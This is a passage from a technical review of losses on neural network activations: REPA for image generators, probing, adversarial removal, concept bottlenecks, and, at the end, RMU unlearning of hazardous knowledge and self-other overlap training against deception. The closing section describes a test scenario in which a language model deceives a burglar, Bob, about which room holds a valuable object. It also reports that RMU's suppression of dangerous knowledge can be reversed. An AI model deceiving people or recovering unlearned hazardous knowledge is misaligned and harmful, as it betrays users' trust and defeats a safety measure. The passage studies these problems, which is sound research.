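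Their explanation is that the two networks need different information. DINOv2 has learned to recognise what an image shows regardless of small details, so its features omit much of the fine texture that a generator has to produce. Early in training, the generator lacks even the coarse layout, so DINOv2's features help. Later, the loss keeps the generator's hidden states close to these features, which lack the detail it still has to learn. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that the early speed-up was almost unchanged when they gave DINOv2 blurred images. The gradients also agreed better at medium noise, where the generator settles the layout, than at low noise, where it refines texture.

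HASTE's remedy is to turn off the alignment loss partway through training. Until then, it also uses a second loss that trains the generator's attention to resemble DINOv2's. The table shows the FID of SiT-XL/2 for different stopping points.

| Both alignment losses | FID at 400,000 steps | FID at 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never stopped | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Stopped at 250,000 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Stopped at 400,000 | 5.5 | 7.4 |

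Stopping at 250,000 steps was clearly best when measured at 500,000 steps, but at 400,000 steps it had been worse than not stopping. Such a large reversal within 100,000 steps suggests that the scores fluctuate a good deal, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Smaller models gave more consistent evidence for stopping, which lowered FID from 21.3 to 19.6 in one and from 8.9 to 7.9 in another.

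The table also overstates the harm from REPA, because its results combine two alignment losses. When REPA was used alone and never stopped, FID was 7.5 at 500,000 steps, and in the original work it fell to 5.9 by four million. Continued alignment in this setting therefore slowed the generator's progress but didn't reverse it. With guidance, HASTE matched but did not beat REPA's best score of 1.42, reaching it in 2.5 million steps instead of four million.

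*Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a technical report on a video generator, also describes turning REPA off for the same reason once training moves to 360-line video. *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?* (2026) proposes AdaREPA, which guides the alignment using scores computed from gradients. After 400,000 steps, AdaREPA had a lower FID than both REPA and HASTE at three of four model sizes and was practically level with HASTE at the fourth.

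### Choosing the encoder by the wrong measure

REPA also requires choosing an encoder for the generator to copy. Yu and colleagues had found that generators made better images when they copied encoders whose features gave a linear probe higher accuracy on ImageNet, and this accuracy became the usual guide for choosing an encoder. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested that guide on 27 encoders. The correlation between an encoder's accuracy and the generator's FID was only 0.26 in absolute value, so accuracy explained about 7% of the variation in FID.

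A more accurate encoder could be a much worse target for REPA. PE-Core-G has 1.88 billion weights and an accuracy of 82.8%, and using it as the target gave an FID of 32.3 (lower is better). PE-Spatial-B, which was derived from PE-Core-G and tuned for spatial tasks, has 80 million weights and an accuracy of 53.1%, but it gave an FID of about 21. SAM2-S, an encoder from a model that outlines objects, had an accuracy of only 24% and still gave better images than PE-Core-G.

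What did predict image quality was spatial structure, the pattern of similarities between patches of the same image. Singh and colleagues' simplest measure is

LDS = (average cosine between nearby patches) − (average cosine between distant patches)

An encoder scores high if its features vary across an image, and low if every patch gets nearly the same vector. This measure and three similar ones had correlations with FID of between 0.85 and 0.89.

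They also changed the target directly, by adding a multiple α of DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image to every patch vector. As α rose from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of the patch features rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. This can happen because the summary vector adds information about the whole image to each patch but makes different patches harder to tell apart. For example, suppose a patch of dog is (1, 0, 0), a patch of grass is (0, 1, 0) and the summary vector is (0, 0, 1). The cosine between dog and grass is 0. Adding half the summary vector to each gives (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), and the cosine rises to 0.2.

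The finding led to two small changes to REPA, and the modified method is called iREPA. The first change subtracts most of the average patch vector from the target and rescales the result. The second replaces the projector, which tended to blur differences between patches, with a convolution that combines each patch with its neighbours. The table gives FID without guidance for SiT-XL/2 trained with REPA and with iREPA.

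| Target encoder | REPA, 100,000 steps | iREPA, 100,000 steps | REPA, 400,000 steps | iREPA, 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 19.3 | 16.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| DINOv3-B | 21.4 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| WebSSL-1B | 25.5 | 16.6 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| PE-Core-G | 32.3 | 18.1 | 10.4 | 7.8 |

The gains were largest for the encoders that had done worst, as one would expect if poor spatial structure was their problem. The gains also shrank with training. For DINOv2-B, they fell from 2.4 points at 100,000 steps to 0.2 at 400,000. The correlations across 27 encoders were measured at 100,000 steps, so they are a better guide to how quickly an encoder helps than to the quality of the finished generator.

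A linear probe on ImageNet measures how easily the category can be read from an encoder's features. These generators already receive the category as an input, so probe accuracy mostly reflects the information they need least. Accuracy was still a reasonable first guess, because features that identify objects seem useful for generating them, and the first encoders tested fitted the pattern. Singh and colleagues mention that their own original predictions were also wrong.

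Comparing more encoders exposed the mistake, but adding the summary vector was a more informative test because it deliberately raised the supposed measure of quality and showed how the images changed. Spatial structure has passed a version of that test, since iREPA increases it and the images improve. Goodhart's law suggests that it could still fail as a measure if optimised more strongly. For example, an encoder that ignored the image and gave each patch a smooth code for its position would score well on LDS, but a generator could learn nothing useful about images from it.

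The two studies use the word "global" differently. Wang and colleagues say that REPA transmits "global structure", which includes the layout of dog and grass that remains when blurring removes an image's texture. Singh and colleagues call that layout spatial structure. They find that global information matters little, but by this they mean what is left after averaging over the patches, which removes the layout.

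Later work has supported the spatial account. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) combines REPA's loss on single patches with a loss on the relations between patches. It reports better images at every alignment depth tested and with a range of encoders.

### Giving the generator part of the target

Information that makes a poor target can still be a useful input. Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, split REPA's similarity into two parts. If ȳ is the average of the target's patch vectors, each scaled to length 1, and ỹ_n is what remains of patch n after subtracting it, and h̄ and h̃_n are the same for the generator's projected hidden states, then

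average cosine = ȳ·h̄ + (1/N) Σ_n ỹ_n·h̃_n

The first term covers the image as a whole, and the second covers the differences within it. When the match to DINOv2-B is perfect, the first term contributes 0.29 of the total of 1. Training the generator on each term separately showed that REPA's benefit came mainly from the second, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' results.

They then gave the generator the average vector as an extra input. REPA had taught the network this vector poorly, because a very noisy image reveals little about its content beyond the category, which the network already knows. Combining the input with the full REPA loss made the hidden states match the image-level part much better than the separate effects of the two would predict, and also improved their match to the differences between patches. After 400,000 steps, FID was 9.3 in a small model, compared with 24.4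 for REPA alone, and 3.5 in a larger one, compared with 10.0. During generation there is no image from which to compute the average, so a second, separately trained model has to generate it. Some of the improvement therefore comes from dividing the work between two generators rather than from a better hidden-layer loss.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) also argues against using the representation only as a target. It claims that discarding the projector after training, as REPA and most of its successors do, is not the best choice, and shows better images than REPA's at the same number of steps.

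### Doing without an outside encoder

If a fixed encoder eventually limits a generator, an alternative is to use the generator's own features, which improve as it trains. In *Representation Alignment for Diffusion Transformers without External Components*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an early layer of the generator, given a noisier image, to match a later layer given a cleaner one. After four million steps, the generator's FID was 7.27, which was better than without alignment but much worse than REPA's 5.89.

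Chefer, Esser and colleagues, most of them at the image-generation company Black Forest Labs, introduced Self-Flow in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (2026). The method adds more noise to some patches of an image than to others. A slowly updated copy of the network receives the same image with the lower noise level throughout, and the network learns to predict the copy's hidden states. To predict them for the noisier patches, it has to use information from the cleaner ones. After four million training steps, Self-Flow's FID was 5.70, slightly better than REPA's, but REPA had a better Inception Score, another measure of image quality.

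Chefer and colleagues made a more telling comparison on text-to-image generation, where they computed the Fréchet distance with DINOv2's features instead of Inception's. REPA trains the generator's hidden layer to match those same DINOv2 features, yet by this measure its images were further from real ones than Self-Flow's, at 173.4 compared with 168.0.

When larger and newer DINO encoders replaced DINOv2-B, the images got worse as the encoders got stronger. In video generation, aligning with either V-JEPA 2 or Depth Anything 3, which seemed better suited to video, gave worse results than no alignment.

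Similarity to an encoder may still be a useful indicator of image quality. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes measurements in which generators trained without REPA resembled DINOv2 more closely when they were larger and trained longer. It also notes that REPA-E, a variant that trains the image compressor along with the generator, uses such a similarity score as a proxy for image quality. But larger size and longer training improve both the features and the images, so the two can improve together without one causing the other. In comparisons between encoders used in REPA, by contrast, a higher score for the features often came with worse images.

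### Generators that work on pixels

The clearest case of harm comes from generators that work directly on pixels instead of compressed images. *Representation Alignment for Just Image Transformers is not Easier than You Think* (Shin, Kim and Shim, 2026) applied REPA to one such generator, JiT. FID got worse as training continued, and the images became less varied. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that variety was lost among images with similar content. This fits the capacity explanation, since matching an encoder that gives similar photographs nearly the same features does not train the generator to keep them distinct.

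*RouteREPA* (2026) looked for the missing information in the hidden layers. Images reconstructed from JiT's intermediate activations were less accurate with REPA, but the effect did not appear in a version of JiT that works on compressed images. Compressed images have already lost some fine detail, so the generator has less to preserve. Wang, Ni and colleagues had found the same kind of information loss in the early blocks of locally trained classifiers.

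RouteREPA lets the two objectives use different parts of the hidden layer. Small learned routers send some of each activation to the alignment loss and some to the blocks that produce the image. This leaves room in the layer for information that the encoder would discard, so RouteREPA doesn't end the alignment when the objectives conflict, as HASTE does. The largest model needed fewer than 100 epochs to match 600 epochs of ordinary JiT training.

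## Probes, and networks trained to hide or display information, 2015 to 2022

In image generation, linear-probe accuracy was a poor guide to which encoder a generator should copy. Language model researchers had already encountered a more general form of this problem, because a probe can succeed without revealing much about the network. Other researchers trained networks to make probes fail, or to display chosen facts in a hidden layer. They often got the result they wanted, but the layer still held other information.

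### What a successful probe shows

Alain and Bengio attached probes throughout ResNet-50 and trained each one to classify ImageNet images. The error fell with almost every successive probe, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, so the falling error means that information about the category becomes easier to extract, not that it increases.

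Probes can also reveal faults that do not show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 layers, too many to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. This made the network trainable, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

They also found that the layers of a small, untrained digit network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Probe results therefore call for caution, because a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing.

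In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo's training did not involve these labels, so a probe had to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

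| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't help consistently. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better with random targets (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

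Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

This explanation implies that accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the method. Random labels are easier to memorise when a layer identifies words clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem when it found its own kind of probe to be the least selective, although its other tests had indicated the opposite.

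A control also has to account for the shortcut a particular probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. Its control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

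### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Even a selective probe can read information that plays no part in the network's behaviour, such as the information in the idle unit h3 from the first section. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict it from the trained model's activations.

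Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting a property from the activations and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. If a linear probe reads the direction w, they replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the reading w·h is 4. The formula gives h′ = (1, −1), whose reading is 0. The property may still be readable from other directions, so they trained a new probe on the edited activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe could do little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

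They applied this to BERT's last layer, then had BERT predict the words of a text. In the first experiment BERT could see those words, so its accuracy started at 94%.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
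| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information from the network did not harm word prediction. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

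The 87-point drop for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it seems, because removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, BERT predicted hidden words from their context, as it does in training, and removing either grammatical relations or random directions lowered its accuracy to 4.7%. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

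The second experiment also qualifies the finding about phrase boundaries. Removing information about them lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. When Elazar and colleagues edited earlier layers instead, removing phrase boundaries had the largest effect in the middle layers, so a network can use a property in earlier layers but not in the last one.

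Part of speech showed a similar mismatch. For hidden words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around the third layer and at the last one, but probes could detect it accurately only towards the end of the network. Choosing the layer with the best probe would therefore have missed the layers around the third, where the information also mattered.

BERT also failed in the expected way. Without part-of-speech information, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words from other parts of speech, such as "rotate", "say" and "final". Its accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

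The method removes information about the target only if a linear probe can detect it, and it may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. Later layers could sometimes reconstruct the deleted information.

Some interventions, however, have supported probes' findings. Belinkov cites a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations. The model became better at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects on examples designed to test this, so the probe had found information the model used. Belinkov concludes that probing can show how easily a property can be extracted from one representation compared with another, but that researchers need an intervention to find out whether the network uses the property. He also found few cases in which probing experiments had led to better models.

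### Gradient reversal

At the end of their paper, Alain and Bengio suggested training a network so that some of its layers become useless to linear classifiers. They wondered whether this would handicap the network or whether it "would simply adjust without any trouble". Ganin and Lempitsky (2015) had already used a closely related method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They trained hidden layers to defeat a classifier so that the network would work on a new kind of image.

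Suppose there are labels for computer-generated traffic signs but none for photographs of real ones. A network trained on the generated signs may rely on features that real signs lack. Ganin and Lempitsky split the network into a feature extractor and a label predictor, and attached a domain classifier that tries to tell from the features which set an image came from. The extractor and the label predictor minimise

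E = L_label − λ L_domain

while the domain classifier minimises L_domain. The minus sign trains the extractor to make the two sets of images indistinguishable.

One added layer makes this possible with ordinary backpropagation. It passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. If the derivative of the domain loss with respect to some activation is −0.2, gradient descent would normally raise that activation to help the domain classifier. With λ at 1, the extractor receives +0.2 and lowers the activation instead. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is unreliable early in training.

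| Labelled images | New images | Without reversal | With reversal | Trained on labelled new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Same digits on photographs | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Generated numbers | House numbers | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Generated traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

These are gains in behaviour, measured on the new images themselves. The method failed in the harder direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers.

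Without labels for the new images, no one can measure accuracy on them, so Ganin and Lempitsky proposed relying on low error on the labelled images and high error from the domain classifier. They had found that adaptation tended to work when both were present. But indistinguishable features don't guarantee correct answers. If each set is half cats and half dogs, the extractor could give new cats the features of labelled dogs, and new dogs those of labelled cats. The domain classifier could then only guess, but the label predictor would get every new image wrong. The theoretical bound they use to justify the method includes an extra term for the error that remains in such cases, which the domain classifier doesn't measure.

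Their argument also requires the domain classifier to be the best possible one for the current features. Otherwise, its loss does not indicate how similar the two sets of features are. The features change with every update during training, so the classifier may lag behind.

### When the adversary fails but the information remains

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested what happens when that condition does not hold. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment, labelled using emojis they had removed from the text, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. During training, an adversarial classifier tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's last hidden state, and gradient reversal trained the network to prevent this. The race labels were estimates based on location and dialect. The data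 was evenly split on each attribute, so guessing would be right half the time.

In the sentiment network, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to about 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, on the same data and with the same architecture as the adversary. The attacker's accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

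| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training eliminated nearly 60% of the attacker's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment network. For gender it eliminated only about 16%, even though the adversary trained on gender was also close to chance.

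An adversary can fail to predict an attribute that the network still encodes. Suppose one activation is +1 for younger authors and −1 for older ones. The adversary learns this rule, and the reversed gradient pushes the network to swap the signs. The adversary is then wrong about everyone until it learns the new rule, and the network swaps the signs again. Over time the adversary is right about half the time, but an attacker trained on a frozen copy of the network would always be right. Even an adversary that is wrong every time is no evidence that the attribute has been removed, since reversing its answers would recover the attribute perfectly.

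Elazar and Goldberg did not test whether their networks behaved like this. They did find that attackers could also recover the attributes from the training tweets, which ruled out the possibility that the network and the adversary had cleaned those tweets without generalising to others. They also found that the tweets whose writers the attackers classified consistently tended to contain rarer words, which may have received too few updates for the adversary to clean them up.

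They tried making the adversary larger, weighting it more heavily and using several at once. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Restarting the adversary from new weights at regular intervals brought no further improvement. In a version of the data where sentiment and race were correlated, larger adversaries made the leak worse, raising the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to between 64% and 69%.

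An earlier study of private text representations had reported only the adversary's accuracy. Given these results, a score from the classifier used in training is not enough, and a new classifier is needed to check it. Later work on language models uses held-out and retrained probes for the same purpose.

The attacker's success does not show that the network used race to predict sentiment. As amnesic probing brought out, a classifier may recover an attribute whether or not the network's predictions depend on it. Dependence would be ruled out if no classifier could recover the attribute.

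### Training a model to look at the right part of an image

In the adversarial experiments, the measurement taken from the layer improved more than the layer itself did. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, the model's behaviour also improved, but not for the reason the designers had given.

Visual question answering models often answer from the wording of the question. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can ignore the picture, answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour, and usually be right. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises this by giving each type of question different common answers in training and in testing.

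Two methods, HINT and SCR, were designed to solve the problem by training the model to use the relevant part of the picture. Both measure how sensitive an answer is to each image region, using the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that region's features. HINT trains the model so that the ranking of these sensitivities matches human judgements of which regions matter. SCR penalises a correct answer that is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Both methods raised test accuracy by eight to ten points.

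Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human judgements, so the loss favoured irrelevant regions. In others they assigned importance at random, either once or afresh on every pass through the data. The standard model, trained without any of these losses, scored 84.0% on the training set and 40.1% on the test set.

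| Regions favoured by the loss | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The original explanation was that the loss improves answers by making the model rely on the relevant region. Training on irrelevant regions does not do this, so if that explanation were correct, most of the gain should have disappeared. All of it remained, so the gain must come from something the four versions share.

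The versions also agreed about which questions they got right. For HINT, the version with relevant regions matched the others on 90% to 92% of test questions, and the standard model on 84%. This suggests that the gains have the same cause, though relevant regions could still help by improving where the model looks while random ones help equally in some other way.

All the versions perform worse in training. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra losses disrupt the model's memory of common answers. This helps when the common answers change but should hurt when they stay the same, as they do in VQAv2. There, training on relevant regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

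They tested the explanation with a loss that contains no information about images. It trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, while the usual loss continues to train it on the correct answer. Applying the new loss to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

The grounding losses had some effect, since models trained on relevant image regions were better at identifying them than models trained on the other regions. But even when the models answered correctly, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones 70% of the time for HINT and 80% for SCR. The small improvement in the internal measure did not visibly improve accuracy.

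The control therefore undermines the explanation of these particular gains, but it doesn't show that looking at the right region is useless. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features given to such models often don't contain the relevant object. When they corrected for this in training and testing, grounding methods became much more effective.

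### Concept bottlenecks

A more direct way to control what a network uses is to let it use nothing else. Koh and colleagues proposed this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of their network predicts a set of human-labelled concepts from an image x, and the second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

One task was to grade arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, with clinical signs as the concepts. Another was to identify 200 species of bird from 11,788 photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A person can inspect the predicted concepts, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes.

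The concept labels are meant to make the middle layer readable, whereas the hints in "Knowledge Matters", which were also labels for a middle layer, were meant to make the task learnable. Designers can train f on the true concept labels, train it on the predictions of an already trained g, or train f and g together by adding a concept loss, weighted by λ, to the task loss.

Koh and colleagues' models had competitive accuracy on the tasks and predicted the concepts with less error than linear probes on ordinary networks did.

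The next year, Margeloiu and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. One likely reason is that all training images of a bird species have the same concept labels, so a photograph has a label for wing colour even when the wing is out of sight. A network can match these labels by recognising the species and then listing its attributes, which reverses the intended order.

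Mahinpei and colleagues described a further problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). The exact value of a concept score, usually a probability, can carry information that the concept does not. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The network could give "red wing" a score of 0.91 for the first species and 0.99 for the second. Both scores correctly indicate red wings, but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart.

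The concept loss does little to prevent this. Scores of 0.91 and 0.99 have an average cross-entropy of 0.052, compared with 0.010 if both were 0.99. Encoding the species this way adds 0.042 times λ to the total loss, which is 0.00042 at the λ of 0.01 that Margeloiu and colleagues used for the bird data. It can lower the task loss by up to 0.693, the loss from guessing evenly between two species.

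This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as I(y; ĉ | c), the information the scores give about the answer once the yes-or-no concepts are known. In the example, the leakage is one bit, because the concept can't distinguish the species, while the score identifies the species completely.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage on datasets whose concept labels contained no information about the answer. A model that predicted the answer from its concept probabilities was still highly accurate. Rounding each probability to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative labels.

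### Attempts to stop the leakage

Rounding the scores is the simplest remedy, but it usually lowers accuracy and can leave some leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that even yes-or-no concepts can leak if some are irrelevant to the task. A network's mistakes on an irrelevant concept can follow a pattern that depends on the answer, and the second part can learn it.

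In 2022, Havasi and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy with a side channel that carries extra information around the concepts. The answer then no longer depends on the concepts alone, so correcting a concept has less effect. But restricting the second part of such a model to the concepts can lower accuracy substantially, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes. This is expected if the chosen concepts don't contain everything the task requires.

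*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective. Training a layer to predict a concept ensures that the layer contains enough information about that concept, but does not limit what else it contains. The paper's Minimal CBMs add this limit by training each part of the layer to keep only the information relevant to its own concept.

Researchers have also developed ways to measure leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a score that *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced. For concept i it is

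CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The benchmark averages this over all the concepts. In the example of the two species, the score is 1, the highest possible value.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept with a list of numbers scored 0.098. ECBM had by far the lowest score, 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, which defeats the purpose of a bottleneck.

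*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test with the same logic as the random labels for ELMo and the random regions for question answering. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so they carry no information about the image or the answer, and retrains the model. A model that really depends on its concepts should then do no better than chance. Models with yes-or-no concepts performed close to chance. LF-CBM, which scores concepts by automatically comparing images with text instead of using human labels, remained almost as accurate as before, because its second part could recover the answer from the exact values of the scores.

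## Losses on the activations of language models, 2024 to 2026

People can word the same request to a language model in many ways, and training on outputs covers only the wordings in the training data. If the model represents all those wordings similarly at some hidden layer, changing that representation might change its answer to all of them. Safety researchers turned to activations for this reason, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives it as part of his case for studying training on internals. Some researchers used a probe's score as a penalty. Others trained the activations toward a target, as in representation matching, or altered them directly during training.

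### Unlearning with a random target

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, so that someone who tricked it into answering would still learn nothing useful. They trained on research papers and code about dangerous subjects, but not on their test questions, because they wanted a method that could remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples.

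Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), applies two losses to one hidden layer:

L = E_forget ‖h − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h − h⁰‖²

Here h is the layer's list of activations for a token, h⁰ is what the original model produces for the same token, and u is a random vector of length 1. c sets the length of the target, and α weights the second term. The first term moves every token's activations on hazardous text towards the same random target. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, where they were.

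Suppose two hazardous passages have activations of (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the target c·u is (6, 8). Once training has moved both activations close to (6, 8), the later layers receive almost the same input for each passage and can't use it to select the right facts. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that such activations give the model low confidence in its next token, which leads to nonsensical or wrong answers.

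An early version of the work by Li and colleagues used a method called CUT. It computed the model's activations for the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some dangerous subject, and moved the activations on hazardous text in the direction of the difference between the two. Li and colleagues expected this to be more precise than using a generic direction, but RMU does not use this difference. The table gives CUT's results. The first two tests have four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. MMLU tests general knowledge and MT-Bench tests conversation.

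| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score changed little, but its scores on virology and computer security, which are close to the target, fell steeply. Its scores on college biology and computer science held up.

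Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. But Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with adversaries had shown that one classifier's failure doesn't prove the information is gone. Later tests recovered some of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes RMU's changes as "easily reversible".

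RMU also constrains activations more than unlearning requires. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes requiring only that the final layer's activations on hazardous text be statistically independent of the next token. It proves that, when both apply to the final layer, a standard measure of this dependence is at most a constant times RMU's first term. Making that term small therefore makes the dependence small, but independent activations can still vary in other ways.

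*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target with a direction associated with truthful answers, and models scored higher on a test of truthfulness while also unlearning. RMU remains a common baseline, though newer methods have outperformed it. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) left two models with less hazardous knowledge and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU did.

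### Self-other overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave their training target a more ambitious meaning than RMU's random vector, which isn't meant to represent anything. Neuroscientists have linked empathy to overlap between the brain's responses to one's own experiences and to other people's. Carauleanu and colleagues reasoned that a model might deceive less if it represented itself and others more similarly.

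Their training data consist of paired prompts. One tells the model that it has the goal of stealing some item and asks which room it would suggest to itself. The other is the same except that Bob has the goal and the suggestion is for Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two lists of activations at one attention layer:

D = (1/d) ‖A_self − A_other‖²

where d is the number of activations in each list.

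The main test uses a scenario in which the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which of two rooms contains it, and Bob asks the model where it is. Sending him to the other room, which contains a cheap object, counts as deception. "Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room" present a similar choice in different stories. The table shows how often the models deceived Bob before and after training, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the distance D averaged over the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers in these models.

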